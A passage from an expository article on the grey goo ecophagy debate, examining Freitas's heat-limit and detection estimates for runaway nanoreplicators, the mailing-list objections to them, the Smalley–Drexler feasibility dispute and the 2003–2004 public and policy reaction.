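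The 20 months in the top row, the best-known number in the paper, assumes machines designed to avoid detection. Freitas chose 285 kelvins because he thought a warming of four degrees was about the least that climatologists would notice immediately. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) called the assumption of stealth absurd. Hotter machines could finish sooner. Those that feed on living tissue would probably have to stay below 373 kelvins, where water boils; sugar breaks down at 433 and wood can catch fire at about 500. In Freitas's table, a limit of 373 kelvins allows a last doubling of 12 days.

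### Why the end is the slow part

Freitas worked through one case with a replication time of 100 seconds, a dissipation energy of 100 megajoules per kilogram and a temperature cap of 300 kelvins. Each kilogram of machines builds another kilogram in 100 seconds and so gives off a million watts. The machines can give off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts before the temperature exceeds the cap, and 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms of them would produce that much. Starting from a single machine, the population reaches that mass in about 66 replication times, or an hour and 50 minutes.

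At that point the machines weigh 50 million tonnes, only 0.001% of the biosphere, and they can no longer grow exponentially. The allowed heat is fixed, so when the population doubles, each machine has to work at half the speed, and the total mass grows at a constant rate of about half a million tonnes per second. Freitas counted about 17 more doublings before the biosphere was gone. The first takes two or three minutes and the last nearly four months. Since each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, all 17 together take about twice as long as the last, or 2 × 10⁷ seconds, which is the paper's figure of seven months.

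In Drexler's bottle, most of the mass appears in the last few minutes, but under the heat limit, almost all of the time passes after the machines are already present in enormous quantities. The replication time also matters much less. A machine ten times slower would reach the limit after 19 hours instead of two, and would then need the same seven months.

The 20-month figure covers only the last doubling, at 285 kelvins, while the seven-month figure covers all the heat-limited doublings at 300 kelvins. At 285 kelvins, all the heat-limited doublings together take more than three years.

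### Checking the heat against the food

Freitas's figures for 285 kelvins imply that the machines would release more heat than the biosphere's chemical energy could supply, though he did not make this comparison himself. The machines release 10¹⁶ watts for 5 × 10⁷ seconds during the last doubling, or 5 × 10²³ joules. Elsewhere in the paper, he put the chemical energy of the whole biosphere at about 10²³ joules. The last doubling would therefore release about five times the energy in all living things, and the full run of doublings about ten times.

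The excess seems to come from how he applied the dissipation energy. The table's values match 100 megajoules per kilogram multiplied by the biosphere's full mass of 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. But the 100 megajoules is for each kilogram of finished machine, and by his own carbon estimate the biosphere could supply only enough carbon for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Building all of them would release about 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to the energy in the food.

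The entire process releases about 10²³ joules of heat, which takes about four months to shed at 285 kelvins and about three weeks at 300. Less efficient machines would not take longer. If the biomass ran out of energy before they had converted it all, they would release the same total heat but build fewer machines. At 3,800 megajoules per kilogram of machines built, for instance, the whole biosphere holds only enough energy to build machines weighing 0.5% as much.

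Sunlight could supply the missing energy, but not within the 20 months. By Freitas's estimate for machines living on rock, covering all the land would yield about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, and at that rate the missing 4 × 10²³ joules would take more than two years to collect. The machines would have eaten the living world long before then. Using sunlight adds no heat to his balance, because it would have warmed the ground anyway, so the limit here is how fast the machines can gather it.

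Two more corrections shorten the time further. Freitas's 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms is the mass of living things including their water, but he multiplied it by the energy per kilogram of dry wood. Dry wood is about half carbon, according to Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*, so the census by Bar-On and colleagues implies about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of dry matter, containing some 2 × 10²² joules. They put the uncertainty in their total at a factor of 1.7.

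| Total heat to get rid of | Time at 285 K | Time at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ J (Freitas's table, all doublings) | just over 3 years | 7 months |
| 10²³ J (Freitas's figure for the energy in the biosphere) | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 2 × 10²² J (energy in the biosphere from the 2018 census) | 3 to 4 weeks | 5 days |

With the smaller heat figures, machines that did nothing to limit their heat would consume the biosphere in close to Drexler's "matter of days", at least if released at many sites. If they were released at a single site, the 26 days or more they need to cross the planet would be the tighter limit.

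### How good is the heat balance?

Freitas described his heat calculation as crude, and some of its simplifications make the machines look faster than they would be. He assumed that the Earth absorbs all the sunlight that reaches it. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), which uses the same equation to study human energy demand, assumes that the Earth reflects 30% of it. With that change, the Earth without machines would average about −16 °C in Freitas's model. He also left out greenhouse gases, which warm the real planet. The two omissions roughly cancel, so his starting temperature of 8 °C is not far from the true average of about 15 °C.

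They do not cancel as neatly when the machines add heat. Greenhouse gases make it harder for the extra warmth to escape, so the real Earth would warm more for the same power. Freitas estimated that a realistic value of ε would lengthen the last doubling by about 40%, and noted that warmer seas would put more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, into the air. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) had taken 10¹⁵ watts as a fairly liberal limit on the extra heat that the climate could bear, a tenth of the ecophagy paper's figure for 285 kelvins. Machines that stayed within this lower limit would take about three years to release 10²³ joules, ten times as long.

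The oceans can store a great deal of heat, so burning the whole biosphere would warm the planet's water and land by only about a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread through all of it. But the machines would be on leaves and bark, surrounded by air, which conducts heat badly. Freitas calculated that if the heat stayed in the machines and their food, the temperature would rise by about 5,000 degrees.

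He then estimated how fast the heat could escape through a layer of still air one centimetre thick. Consuming everything in 10,000 seconds would need a temperature difference of about 7,000 degrees across the layer, while taking six months would need only about four. If the machines can tolerate a difference of 100 degrees, the same formula gives about eight days. He spread the heat over the Earth's entire surface, but nearly all the biomass is on land, and confining the heat to land extends the eight days to about four weeks. The result depends heavily on the thickness of the still air, which varies from a fraction of a millimetre over water to a metre over a field of grain, and strong heating would stir the air. But this estimate does not depend on the planet's heat balance, and it also rules out consumption within hours at 100 megajoules per kilogram.

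### Killing without converting

These times are all for turning the biosphere into machines, and living things would die well before that was complete. McCluskey (2000) raised this objection in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, part of a mailing-list discussion a month after the date of Freitas's paper. He imagined a machine that turns a tenth of the nearby living matter into copies of itself and cuts the rest into pieces small enough to disable it, storing them to digest later. The machine would release most of its heat after the damage was done, so destruction could spread about ten times faster than Freitas's analysis suggested. McCluskey wanted a limit based on the least energy needed to kill a given mass of living things, including the energy to build the machines.

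McCluskey did not calculate that minimum, and the factor of ten was a guess. But the principle is sound, and the 2018 census gives it some support. About 70% of the world's plant matter is in stems and trunks, so machines that ate only leaves and roots would kill the forests while leaving most of the wood standing. He also suggested that machines could carry heat from the advancing edge into areas they had already stripped, but did not work out how much time that would save. His objection makes the heat limit a weaker guide to how long people would have, because the limit applies to the last doubling and most of the harm could come earlier.

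### How slow is too slow?

Freitas also considered machines that consume biomass so slowly that plants replace what they take. As machines lock up carbon and kill plants, less vegetation is left to absorb carbon dioxide, which builds up in the air. The extra carbon dioxide can make the surviving plants grow faster, at least for a time, although one of the experiments Freitas cited cast doubt on this.

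Freitas made two estimates of how fast machines would have to consume the biosphere to outpace its regrowth. The lower estimate used the carbon that forests and oceans were already absorbing each year, equivalent to about 2 × 10¹³ kilograms of new living matter, or 0.4% of the biosphere. The upper estimate used everything that the world's plants and plankton produce in a year, about 5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, or 10% of the biosphere.

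The upper figure is too high, because animals, fungi and bacteria already consume nearly all of each year's growth. Regrowth also depends on the plants that remain, so the threshold would fall as the machines consumed them. Even at 10% a year, the machines would take a decade to consume the present stock. That is far slower than the heat limit requires, and machines that stayed below the threshold would never finish.

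## Whether the machines would be seen and stopped in time

Freitas also concluded that people would notice runaway replicators early and have time to destroy them. He considered machines on land, on the seabed, in the air and on bare rock. For each, he asked what instruments would detect first and how much growth would remain at that point.

### Heat on land

At a replication time of 100 seconds and a dissipation energy of 100 megajoules per kilogram, each kilogram of machines gives off a million watts. Wildfire satellites can detect a source of roughly ten million watts, so ten kilograms of these machines in one place would look much like a fire. A single machine would have ten kilograms of descendants after about 70 minutes.

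An accident at one site would therefore be detected early, provided a satellite was monitoring the area. Machines carried by a wind of 10 metres a second could spread 36 kilometres in an hour, so an outbreak might already be very large when detected by a satellite that passes every few hours. Freitas recommended continuous infrared monitoring from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, and an investigation of every fast-growing hot spot.

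Machines already spread thinly around the world would produce no single hot spot, so for these he used a threshold of about four degrees of global warming. In his heat balance, that takes 10¹⁶ watts, or ten million tonnes of machines copying at the speed above. But the balance gives the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle. By his own figures, the air alone absorbs 5 × 10²¹ joules for each degree it warms, so 10¹⁶ watts would need nearly six days to warm it by one degree. Global temperature would therefore give poor warning of fast machines, though the surfaces they were eating would warm much sooner. He thought satellites could already detect even a conversion lasting six months, in which the machines would be four degrees warmer than the air.

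### Warmth on the seabed

The sea holds more than forty times as much carbon as the biosphere, with 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kilograms in methane trapped under the sea floor and another 3.8 × 10¹⁶ in dissolved carbon dioxide. In the scenario that Freitas called gray plankton, replicators multiply on the seabed and then move onto land in great numbers. Combining methane with carbon dioxide would give them only half a megajoule per kilogram of carbon, 1/200 of the assumed dissipation energy, so Freitas suggested that the machines might carry oxygen down from the surface in tiny tanks.

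He thought that a one-degree difference across 100 metres of water above the seabed would stand out clearly from natural variation. Heat conducts through still water at the rate

I = k·ΔT/L = 0.5 × 1/100 = 0.005 watts per square metre

where k is the conductivity of seawater, ΔT the temperature difference and L the depth of water. Over the whole seabed this comes to about 2 × 10¹² watts. Multiplying by a replication time of 1,000 seconds and dividing by 100 megajoules per kilogram gives 20 million kilograms of machines, which would have used less than a billionth of the carbon in the sea.

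The threshold for detecting the machines by their heat is too low, because currents and tides typically move heat through deep water a hundred or more times faster than conduction does. Heat from the Earth's interior would also mask theirs. Freitas put that natural flow at 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times the amount he hoped to detect. But even if the true threshold is a thousand times higher, the machines would still have used less than a millionth of the carbon when they reached it. The error would shorten the warning by only about two hours, the time they would take to grow from the lower threshold to the higher one.

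Direct sampling could supplement the thermometer readings. Twenty million kilograms of machines, each a micrometre in radius, would amount to about 20 million machines per square metre of seabed, roughly the number of natural cells of that size in the bottom millimetre of water. If the machines drifted upwards, natural cells could far outnumber them, and samplers would have to check many more particles.

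### Dust in the air

The hardest case to defend against is "gray dust", Freitas's term for replicators that float in the air, build themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. They would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because air contains hardly anything else. None of the published designs met that condition, although those four elements made up 91% of one design by weight. Freitas thought such machines would be very difficult to build but possible in theory.

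The supply of carbon and sunlight limits how fast the machines can copy themselves. Carbon would make up 62% of each machine, but carbon dioxide is only a few hundredths of one per cent of the air, so a machine a micrometre in radius needs about 12,000 seconds to collect its own weight. Sunlight supplies enough energy for a copy in 11,000 to 53,000 seconds. A machine takes in both through its surface, and smaller objects have more surface area relative to their weight, so a machine with a tenth of the radius would copy itself ten times faster.

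Ultraviolet light limits how small the machines can be, because it breaks chemical bonds and each machine needs a shield against it. Freitas assumed that a single broken bond would disable a machine and that it had to survive long enough to make 64 copies. These assumptions led him to a core 59 nanometres in radius inside 215 nanometres of graphite, for a total radius of about 275 nanometres. He put this machine's replication time at 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

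The machines fill the sky when their combined shadows equal the surface area of the Earth. That takes about 2 × 10²⁷ machines, weighing 370 million tonnes in total.

| Stage | Time after the first machine |
|---|---|
| Ten machines per cubic metre, which clean-room dust counters could register | 1.4 days |
| 1% of sunlight blocked, which instruments could detect | 1.85 days |
| Sky full | 2.0 days |
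| All the carbon in the air used up | 74 days |

The machines would fill the sky only three and a half hours after the 1% alarm. Dust counters like those used in computer-chip factories would in principle give about ten hours' more warning, but they would have to recognise ten machines among the 20 million particles in a cubic metre of clean country air.

Once the machines fill the sky and catch all the sunlight, their growth stops being exponential. New machines only shade the others, so total production stays at about 140,000 tonnes a second. At that rate, they need another 72 days to use up the carbon. Freitas called this the "opacity brake effect" and relied on it to give defenders time to catch up.

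The two-day figure leaves out the weeks that wind would take to spread the machines from one site. It also assumes strong sunlight day and night. With 100 watts of visible light per square metre, near the round-the-clock average, his formula gives a replication time of four hours. The machines would then fill the sky in 11 days, and growing from 1% coverage to full would take 19 hours. Even a "full" sky would let through more than a third of the light, because randomly scattered machines overlap. Most plants can survive some days of deep shade, so defenders would have longer than three and a half hours to prevent lasting harm.

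Freitas proposed cleaning the air with a net of mesh with holes 460 nanometres wide. Defensive machines that cannot copy themselves would carry up pieces of the net, join them above the dust and pull the net down through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes, or 88 kilograms launched from each of a million sites, about one per town.

The net would barely have enough capacity. He calculated that the defenders could hold 28 times the mass of a full sky, while machines at full production would make up to 31 times that mass in 24 hours. A sweep that began at the 1% alarm would face about 27 times the mass of a full sky. He noted that a thicker mesh could clean the air in 15 minutes but would need ten thousand times as much fibre, some 44 million tonnes.

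The net would also have to catch nearly every machine. Freitas estimated that when the machines blocked 1% of the light, insects alone would have about 10¹⁶ of them in their breathing tubes, and he proposed quarantine or inspection for insects and birds. If the defenders missed those machines and then stopped their work, the survivors could fill the sky again in about 20 hours. Finney called gray dust an "amazingly virulent threat" and hoped that nobody could build a replicator from those four elements. He had some reason to hope this, since most of the larger designs at the time needed other elements too.

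### Machines on bare rock

The mineral replicators called "gray lichen" would grow much more slowly. They would need 2.6 years to match the weight of all living things, and by then they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents. Freitas thought regular soil sampling would almost certainly find them early, because they should look different from both rock grains and microbes.

The 2.6 years is how long the machines would take to weigh as much as the biosphere, but a much thinner layer could do harm. At the same rate of production, they would cover the land with a layer a micrometre thick in about an hour and a half. However, a coat of grey dust on everything would be hard to miss.

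### Defenders and rules

Freitas argued that defenders would have three advantages over replicators of equal sophistication. They could build and position overwhelming numbers of machines in advance. They could concentrate on attack, while the replicators would have to copy themselves and avoid destruction at the same time. Breaking a complicated machine also takes less energy, material and skill than building one. He added that if the replicators stopped multiplying and turned to destruction, only the advantage of preparation would remain fully effective.

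He also gave a rule for how many defenders are enough. They can hold a population of replicators steady if

M_defenders ≥ (t_destroy/T) × M_replicators

where M stands for mass, t_destroy is the time a defender needs to find and disable one replicator, and T is the replication time. If finding and disabling takes 10 seconds and copying takes 1,000, one tonne of defenders can hold 100 tonnes of replicators. But if the search alone takes three hours, the same 100 tonnes need more than 1,000 tonnes of defenders. The defence therefore depends on how well the replicators can hide, and he assumed that the search would usually be quick.

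As an illustration, he described inspection machines that would enter and examine every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. At 100 seconds per cell, this would take 10²¹ machines, which together would fill 1,000 cubic metres and use about a thousandth as much power as humanity did at the time.

He made three policy proposals. First, he called for an immediate international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators" made of nonbiological hardware. It would exempt software simulations, which he considered essential preparation, and living organisms, which the gene-splicing rules already covered. Second, he proposed the infrared satellites as an extension of existing climate-monitoring programmes. Third, he wanted long-term research on defence, including simulated outbreaks, ways to tell friendly machines from hostile ones and, as the technology advanced, sampling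 of land, sea and air.

Freitas and Merkle repeated the call in 2004, proposing a ban on the most dangerous machines and lighter rules for safer ones. They compared this to the law on explosives, under which anyone can buy a road flare but treaties restrict nuclear weapons.

### Objections to the numbers

In May 2000, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, debated Freitas's paper. Finney, who had dismissed the 20 months because the figure assumed stealth, also disputed the seven months. Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram was for systems not designed to limit waste heat, but the designer of a stealthy replicator would try hard to limit it. At 10 megajoules, the seven months become about three weeks. The time could be even shorter, since it is under three days without the excess heat in Freitas's table.

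Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, defended it. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply to Finney, Bradbury (2000) argued that a machine can save a great deal of energy only by working slowly, and said he knew of no evidence that one could be both efficient and fast. He is broadly right about the physics, since processes that waste little heat generally have to run slowly. But he could not say how slowly, and nobody had measured it, so Finney's objection remains unresolved.

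Finney also thought it odd that the replicators in Freitas's paper were less efficient than green plants, which the paper credited with 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. The comparison fails because that figure measures only the energy plants store. Sugar holds about 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and plants waste many times more energy than that in making it.

In a second message, Finney calculated how little time might pass between alarm and disaster. If machines were already growing all over the world, they would need only six or seven doublings to go from four degrees of warming to enough heat to boil water. Freitas's equation gives closer to five, or about nine minutes at 100 seconds each. The planet would not boil, because by Freitas's estimate all the chemical energy in the biosphere would warm the air by only about 20 degrees, but the plants under the machines would still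 cook. Another message in the thread (2000) pointed out that better instruments would not help much, because machines growing exponentially would have been undetectable a few minutes or an hour earlier. At a replication time of 100 seconds, an instrument a thousand times more sensitive would detect them less than 12 minutes sooner.

Bradbury answered that growth could not be uniform, since deserts, ice and oceans have too little for the machines to eat, and that the machines would show up as local hot spots. He also proposed a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments to sample air and water for by-products of the machines' digestion, such as nitrogen oxides. These measures would work well against an accident, but much less well against millions of outbreaks that began together. In a message of the same title, Eugene Leitl (2000), another member of the list, noted that a satellite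 needs a clear line of sight and that a designed replicator would probably spread quietly before it grew. Catching it would require sensors and defenders across the whole landscape, which would take a long time to develop, install and debug.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an associate of the Foresight Institute and later known for his warnings about AI, found a flaw in the gray dust calculation (*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, 2000). It assumes that one broken bond disables a machine. That is cautious if the aim is to prove that nanomachines can work, but reckless if the aim is to find the fastest possible replicator, because a sturdier machine could carry a thinner shield and copy itself faster. He suggested trying 1,000 or 10,000 broken bonds. In Freitas's formula, 10,000 reduces the radius from 275 nanometres to about 170. The sky then fills in 30 hours instead of 48, and the time between 1% and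 full coverage drops from three and a half hours to a little over two. Yudkowsky was right about the method, but his correction matters less than the assumptions about sunlight. Bradbury replied with a list of ways to destroy the machines, from ion beams to propane torches, which did not address the point.

### Objections to the defence

Other objections would apply even if every number in the paper were correct. Finney said that machines able to inspect every cell on Earth would be among the most sophisticated products of nanotechnology, while the replicators they were meant to stop were early and crude. By the time anyone had built the defence, the replicators "could have wiped out the world ten times over". Bradbury answered that defence would begin with ordinary heat and gas sensors and improve along with the threat. That answers the objection about detection, but it doesn't explain how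 the early defence would destroy the replicators it found.

Yudkowsky doubted that designed replicators would passively let themselves be swept into nets, since any that defenders could detect might also detect the defenders and hide. He compared the paper's reasoning to proving that a computer rejects 99.9999999% of wrong passwords and concluding that the internet is secure. Bradbury replied that replicators busy evading capture would copy themselves more slowly. He expected machines of that size to find each other mostly by touch, so each side would detect the other at the same moment, but a defender could summon help. He compared the contest to an infection, in which the immune system usually destroys a single bacterium but may lose to a large dose. The analogy supports Freitas's argument only if large numbers of defenders are already in place.

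Bradbury accepted that condition. He thought stockpiled weapons could be deployed in days to weeks, so it would hardly matter whether there were seven months or 20, but that without a stockpile even 20 months would not help. McCluskey noted that early detection had not prevented major harm from AIDS, wildfires or military invasions. The clean-up could itself be destructive. Bradbury's last resort was nuclear weapons, and Freitas and Merkle quoted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group, as warning that clearing even one outbreak might mean severe physical disruption of the area.

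Yudkowsky and Bradbury also disagreed with parts of the policy. Yudkowsky feared that calling for a moratorium so early would provoke a ban on all nanotechnology, and thought voluntary guidelines were enough for now. Bradbury believed no ban on small devices made from common materials could work. He wanted legal rules like those for genetic engineering, and defensive designs that international teams would develop openly.

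In a response to Freitas in late 2000, which Freitas and Merkle quote, Joy said that a shield against ecophagy appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas had partly addressed this concern by preferring defenders that cannot copy themselves, since a faulty batch would not multiply. But 10²¹ machines with access to every cell could do great harm without multiplying. Joy's objection bears only on whether people would dare to use the defence and does not change the detection thresholds.

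### Slow, quiet spread

Kurzweil (2006), who was generally optimistic about technology, raised a problem in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that better heat detection would not solve. He agreed that an ordinary outbreak would take weeks to circle the globe. But he imagined replicators that use those weeks to spread, consuming only one in a thousand trillion of the biosphere's carbon atoms, and then multiply everywhere at once. A thousand-trillionfold increase takes 50 doublings, or about 90 minutes at 100 seconds each.

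The 90-minute estimate ignores waste heat. The machines would reach the heat limit after roughly an hour, and finishing the conversion would then take days or weeks. But a heat alarm would not detect them during the quiet stage. One part in a thousand trillion is about a kilogram of carbon worldwide. If the machines were the smallest size Freitas considered, there would be about 5,000 on each square metre of land, among something like a trillion soil bacteria. Only direct sampling could find them. If it failed, the machines would reach the heat output that corresponds to Freitas's four-degree alarm only about four minutes before the heat limit. Freitas had expected a deliberate release to begin quietly, and said that stopping it at that stage would take foresight and extensive surveillance.

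Kurzweil and Freitas discussed whether defensive machines would have to copy themselves. Freitas thought that surveillance, stockpiles and factories making defenders on demand should be enough. Kurzweil agreed for the early stages, but expected that defenders would eventually need to multiply on the spot, as immune cells do. This would break the Foresight rule against replicators that work in the open, so he proposed an exception. In a talk published the same year, Kurzweil (2006) admitted that a self-copying defence, already spread through the biosphere, would look exactly like the first stage of an attack.

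Kurzweil was not persuaded by Joy's fear that the shield might turn on the biosphere, since nobody would choose to live without an immune system to avoid the risk of autoimmune disease. He took comfort from computer viruses, which defenders had mostly kept at the level of a nuisance. Yudkowsky had used computer security to argue the opposite. The comparison supports Kurzweil only where defenders can recover from an occasional failure. People can restore a wiped computer from a backup, but they could not restore the biosphere that way.

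Freitas later looked for a physical reason why the defence might be easier. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, he reported signs that the reactions for building diamond, which seemed very reliable at about −190 °C, might go wrong too often at room temperature. A factory could refrigerate its workspace and check for mistakes, but a microscopic replicator outdoors would have no room to do either, and one misplaced atom could ruin the copy. In January 2008 the Lifeboat Foundation (2008), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, opened a fund whose first aim was to pay for the study, with a proposed budget of $10,000 in the first year and $20,000 in the next.

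## The dispute over feasibility and Drexler's change of mind, 2001 to 2004

Freitas, Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about how to deal with free-range replicators, but all three assumed that somebody could eventually build them. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, rejected that assumption. He had shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of cage-shaped carbon molecules, and he was the leading scientific spokesman for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. In his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that people would "never" see the tiny robots that Drexler had described.

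### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley began by arguing that a robot arm adding an atom to a workpiece would also disturb the atoms around it, because the electrons that hold two atoms together respond to every other atom nearby. He estimated that five to 15 atoms move together in an ordinary reaction, in a space about a nanometre across, and argued that a machine would need a separate arm to control each one. Because the arms are also made of atoms, they could not be thin enough for that many to fit. He called this the fat fingers problem.

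The sticky fingers problem was that an atom would bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm often could not release it in the right place. Smalley considered both problems unavoidable and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". Finney, who posted passages from the article to the Extropians list, thought it contained little new for anyone who knew Smalley's earlier criticisms.

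Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that hold single atoms, and that since 1981 he had argued for positioning whole reactive molecules. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine that positions the molecule does not need a finger for each atom.

Freitas and Merkle answered in more detail. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Ho and Lee had already made a bond this way with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If space around the tip was too tight, chemists could make parts of ten to 100 atoms by ordinary chemistry, and the machine would only have to join them. Similarly, the ribosome never handles a single atom, yet every atom in the finished protein ends up in its proper place.

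Stickiness depends on which materials are touching, so a tip can release a fragment that binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tip. In the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, Merkle described a sequence that he and a colleague had worked out with standard quantum chemistry. A tool pushes a carbon atom into a diamond surface, twists 90 degrees to break part of its bond with the atom, and pulls away to break the rest.

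The ribosome is enough to refute Smalley's claim in its general form, because it puts molecules together in a programmed order without fat or sticky fingers. It does not show that a machine could do the same with diamond, and calculating a reaction is much easier than performing it a billion times without a mistake. Freitas and Merkle underestimated the difficulty. They noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated self-copying device, a set of blocks built in 1957, and the first fully automatic one in 2002. Adding 45 years to the early 1970s, when biologists reassembled a living amoeba from the parts of several others, they suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, but neither did.

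### The exchange in Chemical & Engineering News

In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed Drexler's letter with three more. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Smalley began politely, apologising for any offence and saying that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. He then turned to Drexler's comparison of assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes.

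Smalley agreed that a machine using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he asked where the enzymes would come from, and how the machine would detect a damaged one. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water. He added that living things have never made steel, copper, titanium or a crystal of silicon. A machine whose tools worked without water would, he argued, need a whole area of chemistry "that has eluded us for centuries".

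Drexler replied that the machines he had in mind were factories, with computers for control and conveyors to carry the parts, and that they contained no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming robots. He argued that the machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by pushing two molecules together at one chosen spot and keeping them away from everything else. His calculations suggested that such a machine could carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as a switch in a computer.

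Smalley was not satisfied. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. To get the right reaction, the machine would have to guide many atoms at once along a particular path, which he thought would take something very like an enzyme in a liquid. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that pushing alone can reliably produce was anything but "a very, very short list".

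Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. Chemists had known since 1984 that many also work in organic solvents with almost no water, and the Foresight Institute pointed out that some even act on vapours. This did little to support Drexler's case, because enzymes usually work far more slowly in dry solvents and none builds diamond.

The number of reliable reactions matters more, because Drexler needed enough of them to build every part of a factory. In 2003 neither he nor Smalley could say how many there were. Experimenters have since found a few that work repeatedly, including the placing of carbon fragments on silicon described earlier. This is more than Smalley expected when he said "never", but it is still very far from what a factory would need.

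Even if Smalley had been right about everything, his argument would count more against the industry Drexler proposed than against a runaway replicator. He asked how a water-based machine could ever make a radio or a laser, but a grey goo machine would only need to make more of itself out of living matter. Bacteria do that in water, with the chemistry Smalley thought so limited.

The physicist Richard Jones took a position between the two in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). He thought Drexler's machines broke no physical law, but that their designers had underestimated how strange conditions are at the nanoscale. Molecules constantly bombard anything so small, so its parts shake and bend. Surfaces also cling to each other strongly, so a tiny submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Living cells use the shaking to move molecules around and the stickiness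 to fold them into shape, whereas Drexler's rigid gears would have to work against both.

Jones also pointed out that grey goo would require an artificial organism better suited to the Earth than the ones that evolved here. He thought this unrealistic for at least 20 years, and no such organism has appeared in that time. He also suggested that evolution may already have found the best solution or something close to it, but this is more doubtful. Rabbits were no better designed than Australia's local animals, yet they overran the country because little there ate them or made them ill. A replicator made of unfamiliar material might have the same advantage.

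### *Prey*, the Prince of Wales and the Royal Society

Smalley ended the exchange with Drexler by describing a recent talk he had given to about 700 pupils in Houston, who wrote essays beforehand on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half of the 30 best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. According to Baum, Smalley also believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, which the US government was funding heavily.

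Thirty essays from one school district are weak evidence of what the public thought, but the subject had been in the news for a year. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, a company loses control of a swarm of tiny flying machines in the Nevada desert, and the swarm breeds and learns to hunt people. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) credited the book with starting the current bout of "nano-angst". Scientists' real fear was that the public would reject their work as Europeans had rejected genetically modified crops.

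The ETC Group, a small Canadian campaigning organisation that had fought those crops, issued an 80-page report called *The Big Down* in January 2003. The report called for a stop to all research on molecular manufacturing and a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003). Most of it covered other issues, such as whether very small particles are poisonous and who would own the technology. Only four pages dealt with molecular manufacturing, by the count in ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003). But ETC Group's *Green Goo* (2003), a newsletter from the same winter, called grey goo a plausible outcome.

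The prince in that title was Charles, then Prince of Wales, who had ordered several copies of *The Big Down*. At the end of April 2003, newspapers reported that he wanted to discuss nanotechnology with scientists from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003) quoted the phrase "enormous environmental and social risks". The tabloids wrote instead about the end of the world. BBC News' *Sainsbury cool on 'nano-nonsense'* (2003) reported that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, soon assured the country that grey goo would not wipe it out.

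The Prince of Wales set out his own view in July 2004. In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that robots smaller than viruses would devour the planet. He was concerned instead that only about 5% of the European Union's nanotechnology funding went to environmental, social and ethical questions, and he wanted to know who would bear the risks and whether the technology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

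In *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003), ETC Group complained that industry was using grey goo as a straw man while ignoring the particles already on sale. The group later searched the web for the words "Drexler", "goo", "Crichton", "Prey" and "fear" and found 60 separate pages, including some from *Nature* and *The Economist* and testimony to the US Congress. Only two treated grey goo as a serious threat. One search on words the campaigners chose themselves is weak evidence, but it fits the prince's article, which also reported that only 29% of people in Britain recognised the word "nanotechnology". Much of the alarm seems to have been scientists worrying about what the public might come to think.

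Sainsbury had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study, and they published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society, 2004) on 29 July 2004. The report judged self-replicating mechanical machines too far in the future for regulators to spend time on, and recommended urgent research on the health effects of nanoparticles instead. Ryan (2004), a member of the working group, explained in *Nanotechnology* that the group saw no case for a moratorium or a special regulator, but wanted the law to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, even where the same substance was already in use in bulk.

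This has held up well as a judgement about timing, but it was not a finding that the machines were impossible. It also did not address whether anybody would want to build one once it was possible, a question Drexler had published an answer to seven weeks earlier.

### Factories instead of swarms

Drexler and Chris Phoenix, the director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology* on 9 June 2004. They argued that molecular manufacturing could grow exponentially without any machine that copies itself on its own.

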